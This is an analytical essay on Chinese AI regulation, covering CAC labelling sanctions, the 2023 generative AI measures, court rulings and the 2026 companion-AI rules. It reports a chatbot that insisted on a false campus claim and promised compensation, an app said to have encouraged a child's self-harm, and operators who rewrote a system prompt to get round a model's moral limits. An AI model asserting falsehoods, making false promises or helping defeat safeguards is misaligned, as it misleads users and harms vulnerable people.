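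On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced sanctions on three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying, known abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to AI characters; and Jimeng, a site that generates images and video. It found that they had not labelled AI-generated content effectively, in breach of the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 generative AI measures and the labelling measures. According to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang 2026), local offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel".

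Reuters reported that the CAC gave no details of the penalties, so it is hard to judge how serious the failures were or whether the sanctions hurt ByteDance much. The choice of targets is more informative because all three products make content. The CAC was therefore holding companies to account for marks they were supposed to add themselves, at the stage where marking is easiest.

That same month the CAC started a wider campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase dealt mainly with the technology, including unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed over 6 million items, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Huawei responded by adding a check on filing and labelling to its app store review.

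The second phase turned to content, such as invented disasters, impersonation and material that harms minors. On 2 September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) gives these figures as totals since the campaign began. But the July count of removed items was already higher, so the September figures probably cover only the second phase.

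Many of the second-phase targets, including mass-produced vulgar clips and AI reworkings of characters from the novel *Journey to the West*, would have broken the rules even if perfectly labelled. The same is true of a follow-up in which platforms removed 47,000 items and acted against 3,961 accounts for impersonating public figures, as 界面's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026) reported on 6 November. Some accounts had cloned celebrities' voices to sell goods, and others had spread a false story that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. The CAC said it would press platforms further on their primary responsibility. Because these totals combine missing labels with banned content, they are poor evidence of how well labelling works.

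### Whether the marks can work

Anyone who wants to deceive can remove the marks. A metadata mark does not survive a screen recording, and ordinary file conversion can delete it by accident. The labelling measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are embedded in the picture or sound itself and are harder to lose. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer may never use a service that adds a mark.

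In those cases the platform has to rely on the uploader's honesty or on its own detection software. A related labelling scheme gives some reason to doubt uploaders' honesty. In May 2026 the CAC began pressing for labels on short videos, including staged scenes that viewers might take for real, such as a fictional single father delivering meals with his child. The CAC reported in July that platforms had corrected or added labels more than 1.275 million times in about two months. The AI rules depend on declarations from similar uploaders, although these labels were not specifically about AI.

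A platform may miss Lin's clip or put a "suspected" label on a photographer's genuine picture, and detection will probably get harder as generators improve. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese law article, criticises the measures for overlapping duty-holders, uneven standards and a lack of rules on remedies. It calls for principles on handling wrong labels. These are needed because a platform risks a sanction for missing a label but little for adding one by mistake. If platforms therefore label everything doubtful, viewers may stop paying attention to the labels.

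The argument for putting the duty on companies is that only they can carry it out. The provider knows a file is synthetic when it is generated, while a detector can only estimate this later. The platform distributing the file receives it before viewers do. Viewers do not normally see metadata, and officials could not check every upload. The CAC's announcement of the measures cites public calls to make platforms take more responsibility, and presents labels as a way to alert viewers and trace content to its source.

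This convincingly answers who should mark and check files, but it does not establish that marking them prevents deception. Labels should help most with the many synthetic clips whose makers have nothing to hide, and with clips that other people repost carelessly. With someone like Lin, they make deception take some extra effort and give regulators a second violation to pursue. A better test would be to upload synthetic files without their marks and count how many each platform labels, then upload genuine videos and count how many are wrongly labelled. The CAC's campaign reports include neither figure.

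## Generative AI: the 2023 measures and the courts

The deep synthesis provisions already covered chatbots, but they treat the company mainly as the supplier of a tool that others use. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services hold the company responsible as the producer of what its model generates. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023. The final text, which it issued with six other agencies, is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August.

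Neither the Chinese text of the measures nor the draft contains the phrase 主体责任. The omission makes little difference to companies, because a chatbot's operator still has primary responsibility for information security under the deep synthesis provisions. The measures also impose much of what the phrase covers, such as correcting and reporting problems, as separate duties.

### From the April draft to the July text

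The law firm Han Kun (2023) marked up the differences clause by clause. Most of them favour companies.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Using the technology to offer generated content to that public |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
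| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Content that breaks the rules | Retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to stop it recurring | Retrain or take similar steps, with no deadline |
| Security assessment | Every service, before launch | Only services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability |
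| The rule's own fines | 10,000–100,000 yuan | None |

The draft already concerned services for the public, but because it also referred to development, it could have covered a laboratory still testing a model. Article 2 of the final text excludes anyone who develops or uses the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures therefore do not cover a hospital whose model drafts notes for its own doctors or a company that sells its chatbot only abroad.

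No language model could have met the draft's accuracy standard, because all of them sometimes produce false statements. The softer wording of the final measures later helped a company defend itself in court.

Companies can still be fined even though the measures dropped the draft's fines, because Article 21 refers regulators to other statutes. These include the Cybersecurity Law, whose highest fine for leaving up banned content is now a hundred times the draft's maximum. Dropping the fines mainly helps companies that breach duties found only in the measures, such as the duty to publish whom a service is meant for. Regulators can respond to those breaches with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

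### Producer responsibility under Article 9

Article 9 requires providers to bear producer responsibility for online content in accordance with the law and to fulfil their information security duties. The law firm Zhong Lun (中伦律师事务所, 2024) uses the CAC's 2019 content provisions to explain how a producer differs from a platform. Under those provisions, a producer may not make, copy or publish illegal information and must take steps to avoid making harmful information. A platform has primary responsibility for managing the content it carries. The firm concludes that a service like ChatGPT has both roles.

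A user who makes up a dam collapse and posts it on a microblog is the author of the false report, and the site has failed to catch it. But if a chatbot invents the collapse when a user asks whether the dam is safe, the user has written nothing false, and the company cannot point to another author.

Responsibility is less clear when a user asks for a fake news report about the dam. Article 9 still treats the provider as a producer, but Article 4 also binds users, so both may have broken the rules. The provider must sign a service agreement with registered users that sets out each side's rights and duties. Nothing in the measures lets that agreement shift producer responsibility to the user.

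Article 22's definition of a provider includes anyone who offers generative AI through a programming interface, which lets another company's app call a model. A model developer can thus be a provider even if the public sees only its customer's app. Under the deep synthesis provisions, the same developer would usually be a technical supporter, with fewer duties.

### Articles 14 and 17

Suppose an operator learns that its chatbot praises a terrorist group when users phrase a request in a certain way. Article 14 requires it to act promptly:

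1. Stop generating the content, for example by blocking the requests that produce it.
2. Stop transmitting the content and remove it.
3. Correct the cause, by retraining the model or in another way.
4. Report to the authorities.

If users exploit the service for illegal activity, the operator must also warn them, restrict their functions or cut them off, and keep records.

A host never has to retrain a model. When a microblog deletes a post, that post is gone, but a model can produce the same claim again in different words. Engineers can make this rarer but can seldom rule it out, which was a good reason to drop the three-month limit.

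A provider's duty under Article 14 begins when it discovers illegal content, much like a host's duty under the Cybersecurity Law. But Article 4 forbids generating such content and does not mention knowledge, so a provider could breach it without noticing the content.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm filing from services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability. A private conversation with a chatbot may not meet this test, since the user isn't addressing the public. But officials seem to read the test broadly, given the large number of generative AI services on file. If so, the final text narrowed the duty less than its wording implies. During an inspection, providers must also explain the sources, scale and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how the algorithm works.

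### The provider's legal status

Article 9 sets out how regulators should treat a provider, but lawyers disagree about how a court should classify the provider in a lawsuit. A producer infringes copyright directly whenever its model outputs a protected character, whereas a network service provider can invoke the notice-and-takedown rule, or "safe harbour".

Like Zhong Lun, the legal scholar Yang Xianbin sees the same company as both a content producer and a platform manager. Xiong Qi (2025), a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, argues in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* that the provider remains a network service provider for copyright purposes. He blames the confusion on official documents that do not clearly distinguish supplying content from supplying a service. Chinese courts have usually extended the rules for storage providers to new kinds of online service, and Xiong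 would do the same here. He would also adapt the provider's duties, so that if a particular prompt reliably reproduces a protected work, the necessary measures could include changing the model's parameters.

A case over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, gives Xiong some support. A platform let users create and share models that generated recognisable variations on the character. According to Hogan Lovells, the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted that the platform had not directly created or distributed the infringing images. The court still rejected the platform's safe-harbour defence and held it liable for contributing to the infringement, because it had not taken reasonable care. The intermediate court upheld the result. But users had made the models, so the platform resembled a host more closely than a company would if its own chatbot drew Ultraman on request.

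### The Hangzhou "hallucination" case

The same court then heard a case about a chatbot's own mistake. On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university, and the app gave him wrong information about a campus. 环球网's *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元”,全国首例因“AI幻觉”引发的侵权案在杭州宣判* identifies him as the elder brother of a student who had taken the entrance exam. Liang called the app a liar and told it that the campus did not exist. The app replied that it did, and that it would pay him 100,000 yuan if the content was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after he supplied the university's admissions information, and 浙江法治报 (2026) reports that it then suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

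Liang sued for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the app had misled him and promised compensation. The company replied that a model's output was not a declaration of the company's intent, that it had taken due care, and that Liang had lost nothing.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, reports that the court held the AI's promise of compensation was not binding on anyone. An AI system has no legal personality, so it could not make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent or messenger. The court also found no evidence that the company had programmed the system to offer compensation, and held that Liang could not reasonably rely on a statement that a model had generated by itself.

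The court then chose fault liability over the strict liability that applies to defective products. It classified the app as a service, since its output lacks the stable, inspectable quality standards of a product, and it worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. That left the question of whether the company had been careless:

- **Content.** Providers owe stricter review of illegal or harmful material. For ordinary inaccuracies, Article 4 of the measures requires effective steps, and the court did not think the company could check every answer.
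- **Warnings.** The company had displayed notices about AI content on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface.
- **Technical safeguards.** The company had used common methods for improving accuracy and had completed the required filing and assessment.

The court found no fault and dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The court added that services in areas such as health care, counselling and emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

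CTILS dates the ruling to December 2025, citing a notice that the court published on 29 December announcing that the judgment had already taken effect. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026, when 浙江法治报 covered it, but the court's notice shows that this is too late.

Liang would have had a much stronger argument under the draft, which required content to be true and accurate. The court also counted filing as evidence of care, so filing can help a provider in civil cases. It is less clear how far the decision would protect a company whose error caused real damage, because Liang had suffered no loss. The judiciary's newspaper 人民法院报 (2026) notes another case in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge.

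### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion guiding courts nationwide on AI disputes. Under Article 3, liability requires proof of fault unless a law expressly provides for strict liability or a presumption of fault. In judging fault, courts should consider the setting, the system's autonomy and transparency, the likely harm, what developers and providers did to prevent the infringement, and what was technically possible.

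Article 7 covers generated content that infringes personality rights, such as reputation and privacy. If the victim notifies the provider, the provider must promptly take necessary measures, such as ceasing to generate the content, and is liable for the harm if it does not. The notice must meet the same requirements as one under the Civil Code's notice-and-takedown rule. If a user deliberately induced the output, that user is liable, and the provider can also be liable if it fails to act after a notice.

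Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, defended this approach on CCTV (2026). He argued that providers cannot foresee every prompt and that there is too much output to screen each answer for infringement in advance, but that they can and should act once a victim has complained.

The opinion has no article on the red-flag rule. According to 人民法院报, the court's adjudication committee said that judges may still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which contains the rule, when a provider ignores an obvious infringement. The rule is easiest to apply when a user misuses the service, because it presupposes an infringing user. When the model generates a falsehood on its own, there is no such user, so a judge would have to extend the rule or rely on ordinary fault under Article 3.

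In lawsuits over reputation and privacy, the court has treated providers much like hosts, even though Article 9 of the measures calls them producers. It left other disputes open, and Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* lists copyright and model training among the unsettled questions.

### One defamatory answer under both systems

Suppose a chatbot tells people who ask about a dentist named Sun that she was convicted of insurance fraud. She was not, and nobody tricked the chatbot into saying so.

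The CAC can act without a complaint from Sun. Article 4 of the measures forbids infringing others' reputation, and any user may report the answer. Officials can demand that the company stop generating the answer, remove it, correct the model and explain its training data. They can summon executives, issue a warning or, in a serious case, suspend the service. They could also fine the company under the Cybersecurity Law if the answer counts as information that the law bans, but Sun would receive none of that money.

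To claim damages, she should first send the company a notice with screenshots and proof of her identity. If the company lets the answer keep appearing, Article 7 makes it liable for the resulting harm. If it stops this promptly, she will probably recover nothing unless she can show that it was already at fault, for instance by ignoring earlier complaints about the same statement.

Even a successful claimant may receive little money. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that damages should be modest, because the provider has usually been negligent rather than malicious and few people see a private chat. He would normally exclude compensation for distress and for losses that arise when others repeat the AI's answer. His proposal that the company send a correction to the users who saw the answer might be a more useful remedy.

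If a patient had posted the lie on a microblog, Sun could still sue the patient after the site took it down. Here, nobody may have to compensate her for the harm done before she notified the provider. Zhou's argument justifies this result when no one could have predicted the answer. It is weaker for questions about named people, because every provider knows users will ask them, and Article 3 allows judges to expect precautions for such questions.

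### When developers produce obscene output

Prosecutors tested the idea of the provider as producer in a criminal case against the operators of Alien Chat, a companion app launched in June 2023 on which users talked to AI characters. The operators connected the app to an overseas language model and rewrote the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to get round the model's moral limits. 扬子晚报 (2026) reports that the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and took in more than 3.63 million yuan. Police experts sampled 12,495 chats by 150 paying users and classed 3,618 as obscene. All but nine of these users had at least one obscene chat.

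The authorities disagreed about which crime had been committed. According to 新京报 (2026), the police referred the main defendant's case as one of producing obscene material, but prosecutors charged dissemination. In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted two defendants of producing obscene material for profit, citing the rewritten prompts, and sentenced them to four years and 18 months in prison. On 3 December 2026 the appeal court changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" but left the sentences unchanged. The new wording suggests that the appeal court, too, saw one service as playing both roles.

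A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, explained more fully why developers count as producers. It convicted six people who had altered a model to generate erotic chat and pictures (法治日报, 2026). The defendants argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users acted within a framework the developers had built, which gave the developers substantial control over the output. The sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

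Neither case means that a provider commits a crime whenever its filter fails. Both groups had deliberately broken a model's safeguards to make money.

### The 2026 measures on human-like interaction

Companion apps have had their own rule since 15 July 2026, when interim measures on human-like AI interaction took effect. The CAC and four other agencies issued the measures on 10 April. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. In June 2025, Chinese media reported that a chat app had encouraged a ten-year-old girl to harm herself, one of the incidents behind the concern about such services.

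The phrase "primary responsibility" (主体责任), missing from the 2023 measures, returned in the rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services. A summary of the rules in GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) begins with "Clearly defining the security subject responsibility", a literal translation of 安全主体责任 (primary responsibility for security). The duty lasts from a service's deployment to its closure. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also lists safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users.

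Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin of Xiamen University object that the rule does not make clear who bears these duties. Their paper, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), distinguishes direct providers, which run the app, from indirect providers, which supply the model or the interface behind it. The December 2025 draft defined "provider" without separating the two, and the final text dropped the definition. Yet Article 11 regulates training data, which the model's developer often holds. Dong and Wang fear that regulators will impose the same duties on both kinds of provider, although a developer may not know that a customer has turned its general model into a virtual girlfriend.

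They propose tying an indirect provider's duties to its knowledge and control. The provider would always be responsible for its training data and basic security, and would have to prevent obvious misuse of its interface. It would share responsibility for a particular app only if it knew, or should have known, how the customer was using the model and did nothing. The distinction matters in cases like Alien Chat, where the app's operators got around limits already in the model. The proposal would also give providers a reason not to ask what their customers are building, so its effect would depend heavily on how strictly regulators applied "should have known".
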